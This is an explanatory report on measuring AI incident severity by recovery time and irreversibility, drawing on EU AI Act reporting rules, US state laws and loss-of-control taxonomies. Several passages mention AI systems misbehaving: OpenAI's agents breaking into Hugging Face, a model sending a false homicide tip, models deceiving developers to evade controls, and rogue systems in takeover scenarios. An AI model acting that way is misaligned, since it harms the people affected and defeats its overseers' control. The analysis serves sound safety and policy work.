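The environmental factors, which come from the EU's directive on environmental crime, are the closest to a recovery scale. An assessor considers the environment's baseline condition, the extent of the damage, whether the damage is reversible, and whether it is short-term, medium-term or long-lasting. The draft gives no lengths of time for these three terms.

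The Act does not explain when a disruption is irreversible, so the European Commission lists five signs:

- a need to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the destruction of specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore
- the permanent loss of a critical site, such as a rail junction or power substation, with "years-long lead times" for repair or replacement
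- the loss of a satellite, if replacing it typically takes years

Only the lost records are irreversible in the ordinary sense. A grid operator can replace a substation and a space agency can launch another satellite, but the draft treats the disruption as irreversible because recovery would take years. In the fourth sign, "permanent" describes damage that an operator could eventually repair. The Commission has therefore defined irreversibility partly by recovery time, without saying how many years recovery must take.

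This approach is sensible in one respect, because it can give an estimate of recovery time almost at once. Nobody can observe a three-year recovery within two days, but an engineer can ask the manufacturer how long a new transformer will take to arrive. That lead time is probably a more reliable estimate than a forecast of how long seabirds or indebted families will need to recover.

The weakness is that several signs concern damage to the equipment, while the Act refers to the disruption. The damage and the disruption can end at very different times, as these invented cases show.

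| Disruption caused by an AI system | Service returns | Full repair | Irreversible under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer burns out, and engineers reroute the power | 6 hours | 3 years | Probably |
| A scheduling system halts a region's trains until staff rebuild its data | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | Probably not |
| A treatment plant contaminates a reservoir | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | Yes, if read literally |
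| A hospital group loses 2,000 patient records | 2 days | Never | Yes |

Only the six-hour power cut is likely to count, even though most people would prefer it to three weeks without trains. The signs are just aspects to consider, so an authority could decide that the power cut was over once electricity was restored, but it would have to ignore the Commission's example of a substation.

### Two days for a substation, ten for a death

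Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report a serious incident to the national authorities. The provider must report an irreversible disruption within two days and a death within ten. These deadlines probably reflect how urgently the authorities need to act, rather than how severe the harm is. A failing grid can affect millions of people within hours, and other operators may be running the same software.

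Irreversibility is an odd choice even as a measure of urgency. A quick report might prevent a reversible disruption from becoming permanent. Once the disruption is irreversible, a quick report can still protect other operators but cannot undo the damage. NIST, by contrast, used to advise computer security responders to deal first with damaging incidents that they could fix easily.

The European Commission reduces this problem by advising providers to send an initial report if they cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. A provider that follows this advice will report most serious disruptions within two days, including some that turn out to be brief.

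The 15-day reporting deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so any delay in detecting it does not count. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip nine days after finding it and 81 days after its model sent it. If Article 73 had applied, a report on the same day would have met the deadline.

Some providers may never have to use the irreversibility test. Article 73(9), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, covers providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* indicates that this limit would apply to sectors covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires companies to report incidents that cause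 or could cause severe operational disruption.

NIS2 also covers reversible disruptions, so the authorities would still learn about a three-week rail stoppage if a cybersecurity incident caused it. But the report would go through the cybersecurity reporting system, and the officials who supervise AI might not see it.

### When the rules apply

The Commission was due to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but it published the draft nearly eight weeks late and gave companies until 7 November 2025 to comment. Officials expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026, according to the notice that accompanied the draft, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version of the guidance to apply from the same month. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the five signs of irreversibility are still a proposal.

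The EU's amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 7 is among the postponed provisions, but the Omnibus does not change its wording or that of Articles 3(49) and 73.

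It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. The Omnibus does not postpone the part of the Act that contains the article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet. The reporting duty therefore probably has little effect before December 2027.

Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. If a benefits agency installed a faulty fraud detector in October 2026, there might be no duty to report its errors under Article 73 for almost four years.

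Under the Omnibus, some providers will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, instead of to national authorities. The deadlines stay the same. The change mainly affects companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, but it also covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

### The Code of Practice

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track and report serious incidents. The National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay this duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the Commission has published a reporting template for these providers and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

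The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more detailed and takes recoverability into account before any incident happens. One characteristic that can help make a risk "systemic" is that its effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse". This covers both permanent damage and persistent damage that would take extraordinary effort to repair. That is more realistic than a yes-or-no test, but the Code does not specify how to weigh reversibility against other characteristics, such as how fast the harm arrives.

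Companies that sign the Code also agree to record the start and end dates of a serious incident, or their best approximations. This is an improvement, since few AI incident databases have a field for the end date. However, the end date records when the incident ended, which can be years before the victims recover.

The rule for closing a case has a similar limitation. A company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Whether an incident is resolved depends on the company's corrective measures, not on whether the harm has ended.

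Suppose the invented benefits agency's fraud detector had run on a general-purpose model. The agency withdrew the last of the wrongful flags after three weeks, so the final report would be due by day 81. By then some of the 1,000 families would still have been catching up, and some of the 200 who eventually lost their homes might still have been living in them. The final report could not include a recovery time for most of the families, and no later report would be due. The deadline still suits the AI Office, which needs to know what went wrong while the company can fix it.

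Early enforcement seems to have the same emphasis. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents. According to a press report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies have changed their practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions is about how long the affected companies took to recover.

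### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act grades harm by how long it lasts or how reversible it is. SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage and applies them to each incident separately. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

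This makes the American thresholds easier to apply, but they can rank incidents in the opposite order to the European one. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack spoils $1.2 billion of refrigerated food and medicine over a weekend, and every system is working again on Monday. Another attack wrecks the pumps of a city's waterworks, costs $900 million and leaves 200,000 people with unreliable water for three years, but nobody dies. Only the first attack exceeds California's threshold, and only the second is an irreversible disruption under the Commission's draft. (The first could still be reportable in Europe as serious harm to property.)

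California bases its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident on urgency. A company normally has 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline depends on harm that might still happen, which is probably a better reason to hurry than damage that is already permanent.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules like these would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. Their framework is a flowchart of eight criteria that leads to one of three decisions: escalate the incident to other countries, send an alert, or discard it. They applied it to ten incidents and considered whether each would have been escalated, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the decision would change.

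Five incidents ended in escalation, two in alerts and three in no action. The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-backed group's use of Claude Code for cyber-espionage. It worked less well for near misses and for harm that built up from many small events.

Irreversibility is one of the framework's eight criteria, but it counts only if permanent damage in one country affects others. The Dutch benefits scandal would probably not meet it, however long the families take to recover. This restriction is reasonable for a framework about international coordination. In the tests, irreversibility, spread across borders and links to earlier incidents all helped to escalate the Russian influence campaigns, so the results don't show how often irreversibility alone would change a decision.

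Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots both passed the severity step, which requires Level 4, once assessors treated the many small harms as one incident. This result is hard to follow because neither case reached Level 4 in any category of harm. The assessors may have applied the scale's numbers too loosely when they judged the combined harm.

Their main warning is about laws that wait for confirmed harm. As they read SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company that lost the weights would know about the theft, but might never learn what the thieves did with them. The only trigger they found without this requirement is SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. (New York's 2025 text went further, because it also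 covered stolen weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.)

Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report smallpox from the first case.

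A rough calculation shows why recoverability matters here. Let p be the probability that serious harm will follow, L the loss that an early report would prevent, and c the cost of a report that turns out to be unnecessary. Early reporting is worthwhile if

p × L > c

If an unnecessary report costs $100,000 and an early one could prevent a loss of $50 million, reporting makes sense at any probability above 0.2 per cent. A law that requires reports only after confirmation in effect raises that threshold to 100 per cent. By then, a report may still prevent a large loss if the harm is reversible, because a quick response can shorten the recovery, but it may prevent almost none if the harm is irreversible.

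But at a probability of 0.2 per cent, 499 out of 500 reports would be false alarms. In its draft, the European Commission interprets the rule on fundamental rights narrowly because it worries about a flood of reports that require no action. Gomez and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping their list short: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.

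The framework is less convincing for ongoing harms. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no single event to report, and a permanent alarm would soon be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and finally set limits on how far the rate could rise.

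This would catch sudden deterioration, but recovery would then mean a return to the usual rate of harm, not people's return to their condition before the harm. If the rate doubled to 0.14 per cent and returned to 0.07 per cent a month later, the system would record a one-month recovery, even though about 500,000 people would still show the same risk factors. If the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent for ten years, the alarm would never go off.

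## Harms from which there is no recovery

The most serious objection to grading harm by recovery time is that dead people never recover, while a population or an economy can recover quickly from many deaths. The same event can therefore get the worst possible grade or a mild one, depending on whose recovery the assessor times.

### Whose recovery counts

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and releases toxic gas. The gas kills 300 people in a town of 60,000 and injures another 2,000, of whom 100 have permanent lung damage.

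| Whose recovery | What counts as recovery | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Production at its earlier level | 4 months |
| The town's economy | Monthly output at its earlier level | 7 months |
| The town's population | 60,000 residents again | 18 months |
| 1,900 of the injured | Earlier health | Up to 1 year |
| 100 of the injured | Earlier health | Never |
| The 300 dead | None possible | Never |

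If the town's output drops by 8 per cent and recovers in a straight line, the cumulative loss is only about eight days' output. Judged by how long the economy takes to recover, a faulty scheduling system that lowers a similar town's output by 2 per cent for three years, without injuring anyone, would be about five times as bad as the gas leak. Output per person would be an even worse measure, because it could rise after the leak if most of the dead were retired.

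One reply is to time each affected party separately, as in the table. This stops a quick economic recovery from hiding the deaths, but somebody still has to combine the rows to rank incidents. If the slowest recovery sets the grade, an accident that kills one person ties with one that kills 300. If the median victim's recovery sets it, the gas leak scores less than a year, because 1,900 of the 2,300 victims recover.

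It helps to report the share of victims who never recover, which is 400 out of 2,300 (300 who died and 100 survivors), or 17 per cent. The coder has to handle the deaths carefully, because treating the dead as dropouts in a Kaplan–Meier estimate means assuming that they would have recovered at the same rate as everyone else. The share who never recover would then be 5 per cent (100 of the 2,000 survivors).

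Another reply is to rank death and permanent injury above any finite recovery time. Most people would agree that killing someone is worse than cutting off their electricity for a month, but a strict ranking also puts one lost fingertip above ten years of poverty for 10,000 people. The ranking is also unworkable for setting limits in advance, because almost every useful activity carries some risk of death. The Norwegian oil formula had the same problem because it set the allowed frequency of permanent damage at zero.

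Cumulative loss avoids both problems by giving death a large but finite weight. Health economists do something similar when they count the years of healthy life lost to a disease. Suppose each person who died in the gas leak would have lived another 40 years, and the 100 people with lung damage lose a fifth of their health for the same period. The other injured people start at half their normal health and recover steadily over a year.

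| Harm | Loss in person-years |
|---|---|
| 300 deaths | 12,000 |
| 100 permanent injuries | 800 |
| 1,900 temporary injuries | 475 |
| Total for the gas leak | 13,275 |
| Scheduling fault, if all 60,000 residents are 2 per cent worse off for three years | 3,600 |

The gas leak now counts as nearly four times as bad as the scheduling fault, which is at least the right order. But the method also has the uncomfortable results that killing someone with eight years left to live counts a fifth as much as killing someone with 40, and that enough small losses can outweigh any number of deaths. It is probably best to report separately how many people can never recover, and to use the combined total only when somebody needs a single figure.

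### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a different argument for giving irreversible harm extra weight, based on what people may learn later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applies it to land that an owner might develop. An owner who clears a forest cannot act on later news that it was valuable, but one who waits can still choose to clear or keep it. The value of the information gained by waiting is called the "quasi-option value".

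Suppose a hospital has used AI to transcribe its paper records and can now destroy the paper. Destroying it would save $100,000 in storage this year and $900,000 in later years. There is a 20 per cent chance that the transcription contains serious errors, in which case losing the originals would cost $3 million. An audit will determine by the end of the year whether it contains such errors.

| Choice | Expected gain |
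|---|---|
| Destroy the paper now | $100,000 + $900,000 − 20% × $3 million = $400,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide without the audit | $900,000 − 20% × $3 million = $300,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide with the audit | 80% × $900,000 = $720,000 |

A manager who forgot about the audit would destroy the paper now, since $400,000 is more than $300,000. A manager who took it into account would wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with and without the audit, $420,000. When the manager would otherwise go ahead, it also equals

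quasi-option value = chance of bad news × net loss avoided

Here that is 20 per cent of $2.1 million, because keeping the paper avoids a $3 million loss but gives up $900,000 in savings.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend the argument against critics but stress that an irreversible action can still be the right one. If destroying the paper saved $500,000 this year instead of $100,000, the expected gain would be $800,000 and the hospital should not wait. They also agree with one of their critics that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit. It corrects an analysis that ignored learning, so adding it to an analysis that already includes the audit would count it twice.

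The argument also depends on people learning something while they wait. OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, as when an oil company has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, although they think separate research can often answer questions about environmental damage. Delay can also have irreversible effects. With climate change, acting early may waste money that nobody can get back, while acting late allows more permanent warming.

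Estimates of the size of the effect vary. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the equivalent value was more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

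This argument's main limitation for a severity scale is that it concerns decisions people have yet to make. It supports extra caution before an AI agent does something irreversible, but it does not explain why a death is severe after it has happened, when no decision is left to delay. The 300 deaths would be just as bad even if everyone had known in advance exactly what the gas would do, so that waiting had no value.

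### Existential catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises how the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define harm from which humanity as a whole could not recover. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and any permanent, drastic reduction of its potential. Ord treats extinction as one of several ways to destroy humanity's long-term potential, along with a permanent dystopia and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover.

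These definitions compare the outcome with the future humanity could have had, whereas time to recovery compares it with an earlier condition. Suppose people returned to today's standard of living 150 years after a disaster but could never improve on it. The recovery time would be 150 years, but Bostrom and Ord might still call the disaster existential.

The number of deaths is also a poor guide to whether a society can recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that large, healthy populations could permanently lose their influence over civilisation, while survivors of enormous mortality might rebuild. They also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it is recoverable, since a society can still recover after centuries. If a society has not recovered by a particular date, its recovery time is censored, meaning we know only that it is longer than the time observed so far. The claim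 that the society will never recover is a forecast that needs its own evidence.

People disagree about whether survivors of a global collapse could rebuild an industrial society. Optimists argue that survivors would be spread over many regions, would inherit books, tools and refined metals, and would know that an industrial society is possible. Pessimists answer that earlier generations have already used much of the easily reached coal and oil, and that survivors might lose the skills to exploit what remains. Past societies have recovered from terrible plagues and wars, but nobody has seen a global industrial civilisation collapse, so the historical evidence is weak.

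Recovering once may also not be enough if civilisation can collapse again. Let s be the chance that an industrial civilisation reaches lasting safety before it collapses, and r the chance that survivors rebuild after each collapse. If both stay constant, then

chance of eventually reaching safety = s / (1 − r(1 − s))

If s is 50 per cent and r is 90 per cent, the chance is about 91 per cent today and would be 82 per cent just after a collapse. But if scarcer resources cut s to 10 per cent for every later civilisation, the chance is about 74 per cent today and would be 47 per cent after a collapse. The first collapse lowers the chance by 9 percentage points in one case and 26 in the other, even though the survivors are equally likely to rebuild and might take equally long. These probabilities are invented, but they show that recovery time can leave out most of a collapse's effect on the future.

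### Apollo Research's taxonomy

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to put both severity and persistence on a scale for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from policy documents. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then proposed three degrees:

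- *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. That figure is a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios falls below it, but the researchers put the Replit deletion in this category.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. It includes eight scenarios, such as engineered pandemics and the disruption of power grids.
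- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible. The four scenarios here all end in human extinction.

Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has started, so it is closer to difficulty of containment than to recovery time. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as they fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. A gas leak that stops by itself after ten minutes would have very low persistence, even if its victims never recover.

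The graph of the 12 scenarios does not measure the two properties separately, because it uses the same dollar estimate for both. Its scores run from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity and persistence. A market crash that cost $1 trillion but ended by itself in 20 minutes would score 81 for persistence, while a computer worm that nobody could remove, and that had cost $10 billion over five years, would score only 68. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they used one estimate for both scores, and they consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these scenarios. They cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That is a reason to expect the two to be correlated, but the second score still adds no information.

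The cost estimates also leave out much of the harm's duration. One scenario ends in "decades of economic dislocation", which Stix and colleagues price at $16.7 trillion. That is 15 per cent of one year's world output, the size of the fall during the first three years of the Great Depression. They call the estimate extremely conservative. If output instead fell by 15 per cent and recovered in a straight line over 20 years, the cumulative loss would be about $167 trillion at today's level of output. Because the scale is logarithmic, a tenfold larger loss would raise the score only from 90 to 96.

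The $543.5 trillion figure for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion, which values each life at $50,000. US government agencies now commonly use more than $10 million per life. At $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80,000 trillion, about 150 times the $543.5 trillion figure. No price captures extinction, since nobody would be left to bear the economic loss. The extinction scenarios belong in the top category because of their outcome, whatever the dollar figure.

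The graph also has no scenario in which people survive but permanently lose their influence, because Stix and colleagues considered disempowerment too uncertain to include. They accept that money may not be the best measure and suggest scoring each affected person's health or wellbeing instead. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The three categories are useful vocabulary, but the graph is not evidence that severity and persistence rise together.

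### Whether people can regain lost control

Stix and colleagues developed their categories partly because official definitions disagree on whether a loss of control has to be lasting. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control without mentioning regaining control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both include regaining control in their definitions, but in different words.

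| Source | What counts as loss of control | Can it be easy to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People cannot "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes, read literally |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Yes, in principle |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | AI operates outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control" | No |
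| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" | No |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably count under the EU wording, because OpenAI could not reliably direct them. They would not count under the last definition, because the attack ended within four days and stopping it was not extremely costly. The broad EU wording suits a code that requires companies to look for risks before anything goes badly wrong. The narrower definition keeps attention on disasters, although experts disagree on whether these are plausible.

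The two narrow definitions can also give different answers. "No clear path" describes what people know at the time, and somebody may find a path later. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also used this phrase, but the 2026 edition refers to the cost of regaining control. If governments knew from the start that they could regain control by shutting down the internet for a month, they would have a clear but extremely costly path.

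*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates the two halves of the 2026 wording. Governments need a plan for responding when regaining control would be extremely costly. When it would be impossible, no response will help, so they have to prepare beforehand. For example, manual shutdown switches at power stations might make recovery costly instead of impossible. Whether a harm is irreversible can therefore depend on what people did before it happened. The paper also proposes judging a recovery by whether it preserves humanity's future options and continuity of government, as well as by its speed.

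A deeper reason for the disagreement is that "control" can refer to different people and different goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A driver who skids may regain control of the truck and arrive safely. If the truck crashes, the delivery company can send another truck, but a driver who dies in the crash has lost control permanently.

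Chin and colleagues make the same point with the *Titanic*. The captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage but still reached America. Similarly, engineers might shut down a rogue AI system within a day and regain full control of their computers, but a patient who died because the system had disabled a hospital could not recover.

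## Assigning risk tiers from estimated recovery times

Some harms are irreversible, so regulators and developers need a way to choose safeguards before harm occurs. The procedure below converts an estimated recovery time into a risk tier to guide this choice. Its points and boundaries are invented for illustration, and it is not an adopted standard.

### The case for tiers based on numbers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends sorting AI systems by the likelihood and severity of the harm they might cause, an approach the nuclear and aviation industries use for their own risks. A capability test shows what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who might misuse it and what defences they would meet. Numerical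 estimates also help assessors tell whether a safeguard makes a harm less likely or less severe.

In their made-up example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm is acceptable but 5 per cent is not. For minor harm, 85 per cent is acceptable but 95 per cent is not. If the margin of error is too large for numbers like these, they would use scenarios instead, with the full harm in the top tier and partial versions in lower ones. They would use capabilities only where scenarios also fail. They suggest measuring harm in lives, economic damage "or other measures", which could include recovery time.

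### A procedure in five steps

1. Choose whose recovery to time, and write down what counts as recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery from a collapse need not recreate the old institutions and technologies. Similarly, people whose wells have turned salty can recover with piped water from somewhere else.
2. Describe one way in which the AI system could cause the harm. If several are realistic, repeat the procedure for each and keep the highest tier. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998), from the US emergency management agency, classify dams in the same way, by the worst failure that could realistically happen.
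3. Spread 100 percentage points over five recovery bands, according to how likely a randomly chosen victim is to recover in each.
4. Score the recovery band, the number of people affected and the chance of the scenario happening within a year, and add up the three scores.
5. Read off the tier. A total of 0 to 5 is Tier 1, 6 to 8 is Tier 2, and 9 to 11 is Tier 3.

| Score | Recovery band | People affected | Chance within a year |
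|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hours (under 1 day) | Under 1,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | Days (1 day to 1 month) | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 2 | Months (1 month to 1 year) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1% to 10% |
| 3 | Years (1 to 30 years) | 100,000 to 1 million | Over 10% |
| 4 | Never (not within 30 years) | Over 1 million | |

Each step in the last two columns is a factor of ten, and the upper limits of the recovery bands rise by factors of 12 to 30, so adding the scores roughly multiplies time, people and likelihood. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) also uses broad bands, because exact probabilities would suggest a precision that nobody has for unprecedented events.

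Tier 1 might require only ordinary monitoring. Tier 2 might add an outside review and a tested plan for repairing the damage. A Tier 3 system would stay out of use until changes lowered it to Tier 2. Deaths need a separate count because they have no recovery time.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, an AI agent's faulty update takes a council's parking-permit website offline and affects 5,000 residents. The chance of this is 30 per cent a year. Residents have recovered once they have a permit and the council has cancelled any wrongful fines.

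In the second case, an AI agent corrupts the ownership records of 20,000 homes, each with one owner. The chance of this happening is 2 per cent a year. Owners count as recovered once they can sell or borrow against their homes as before.

In the third scenario, an AI system that controls a region's wells pumps them too hard and lets seawater into the aquifer that supplies 2 million people. The chance of this happening is 0.5 per cent a year. People count as recovered once they have safe, affordable water from any source. Khan and Prithula describe harm to physical infrastructure as partially reversible but often slow and expensive to repair, so the estimated recovery time ranges from days to never.

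| Chance that a victim recovers in each band | Hours | Days | Months | Years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Land records | 10% | 50% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Water supply | 0% | 10% | 45% | 39% | 6% |

The assessor then has to choose one band to score, such as the median, by which half the victims have recovered, or the 95th percentile, by which 95 per cent have.

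| Scenario | Score for people and chance | Total and tier using the median | Total and tier using the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 1 + 3 = 4 | Hours: 4, Tier 1 | Days: 5, Tier 1 |
| Land records | 2 + 2 = 4 | Days: 5, Tier 1 | Years: 7, Tier 2 |
| Water supply | 4 + 1 = 5 | Months: 7, Tier 2 | Never: 9, Tier 3 |

The median puts the land records in the same tier as the parking permits, even though 3,000 owners would need more than a year to recover or would never recover. The 95th percentile reflects these owners' recovery times, but it overstates the severity for the water supply, which it scores as if none of the 2 million people would ever recover.

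A compromise is to score each recovery-time band using only the people who would take at least that long to recover, then use the highest total. About 120,000 people would never get their water back, which gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and puts the water supply in Tier 2. The land records get 6 and stay in Tier 2, and the parking permits stay in Tier 1. If the whole region recovers together or not at all, the 6 per cent is the chance that all 2 million people never recover. The total is still 8, because the larger number of people offsets the smaller chance. This method is probably the best default, since it comes closest to the expected harm. Using the 95th percentile is simpler and more cautious.

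The 95th percentile is also very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the chance of never recovering the water supply were 5 per cent instead of 6, the 95th percentile would fall in the "years" band and the system would drop to Tier 2. No expert could defend an estimate to within one percentage point, yet that difference would decide whether anyone may use the system. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend safety buffers. A buffer moves borderline cases up a tier, and it should be wider where measurement is poor and where the risk is greater. A buffer of two percentage points would keep the water system in Tier 3.

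### Drills, past incidents and expert judgement

Restoration drills give the most direct evidence of recovery time. The land registry could wipe a copy of its records and time how long its staff take to restore them. The drill would show how long the registry takes to recover, but not how long an owner takes to recover from losing a sale.

Drills also provide little evidence about rare failures unless many are run, and some harms, such as the loss of an aquifer, can't be rehearsed at all. If 20 drills in a row finish within a week, the chance of a longer recovery could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that figure below 5 per cent takes 59 realistic, successful drills in a row.

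Past incidents include the long recoveries that drills miss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first estimates a risk without AI, using past cases and how often similar events have happened, and then estimates how much AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. Making these estimates separately would suit recovery time, because a hospital probably needs about as long to restore its files whether a person or an AI model wrote the malware.

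Murray and colleagues, however, consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for solid statistics. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market, and some of the slowest recoveries are likely to be from such harms.

Experts have to fill the gaps with their own judgement. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. For the land records, an expert might give a range of two days to three years, a best guess of two weeks, and 80 per cent confidence in the range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. The researchers combine the results by simulation, which gives a range of outcomes instead of a single number.

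*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. An expert who remembers how quickly Replit's customer got the deleted data back might expect every database recovery to take only days.

The same paper recommends Bayesian methods, which update an expert's estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose experts put the chance that an owner needs more than a year to recover at 15 per cent, and the assessor gives that estimate the same weight as 20 observed cases, 3 of them slow. If 4 of 10 comparable cases then turn out to be slow, the new estimate is 7 out of 30, or 23 per cent.

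### What 272 experts were not asked

The study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, shows how such a survey could work on a large scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

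Each expert rated the severity of only the AI risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that they add pragmatic, cost-effective ones. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

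These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimated chance stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and was at least 5 per cent for all 24.

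These figures are averages of opinion. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The study did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks leads to a catastrophe. The risks are probably correlated, so it would be a mistake to calculate that chance by treating them as independent, which would give at least 85 per cent.

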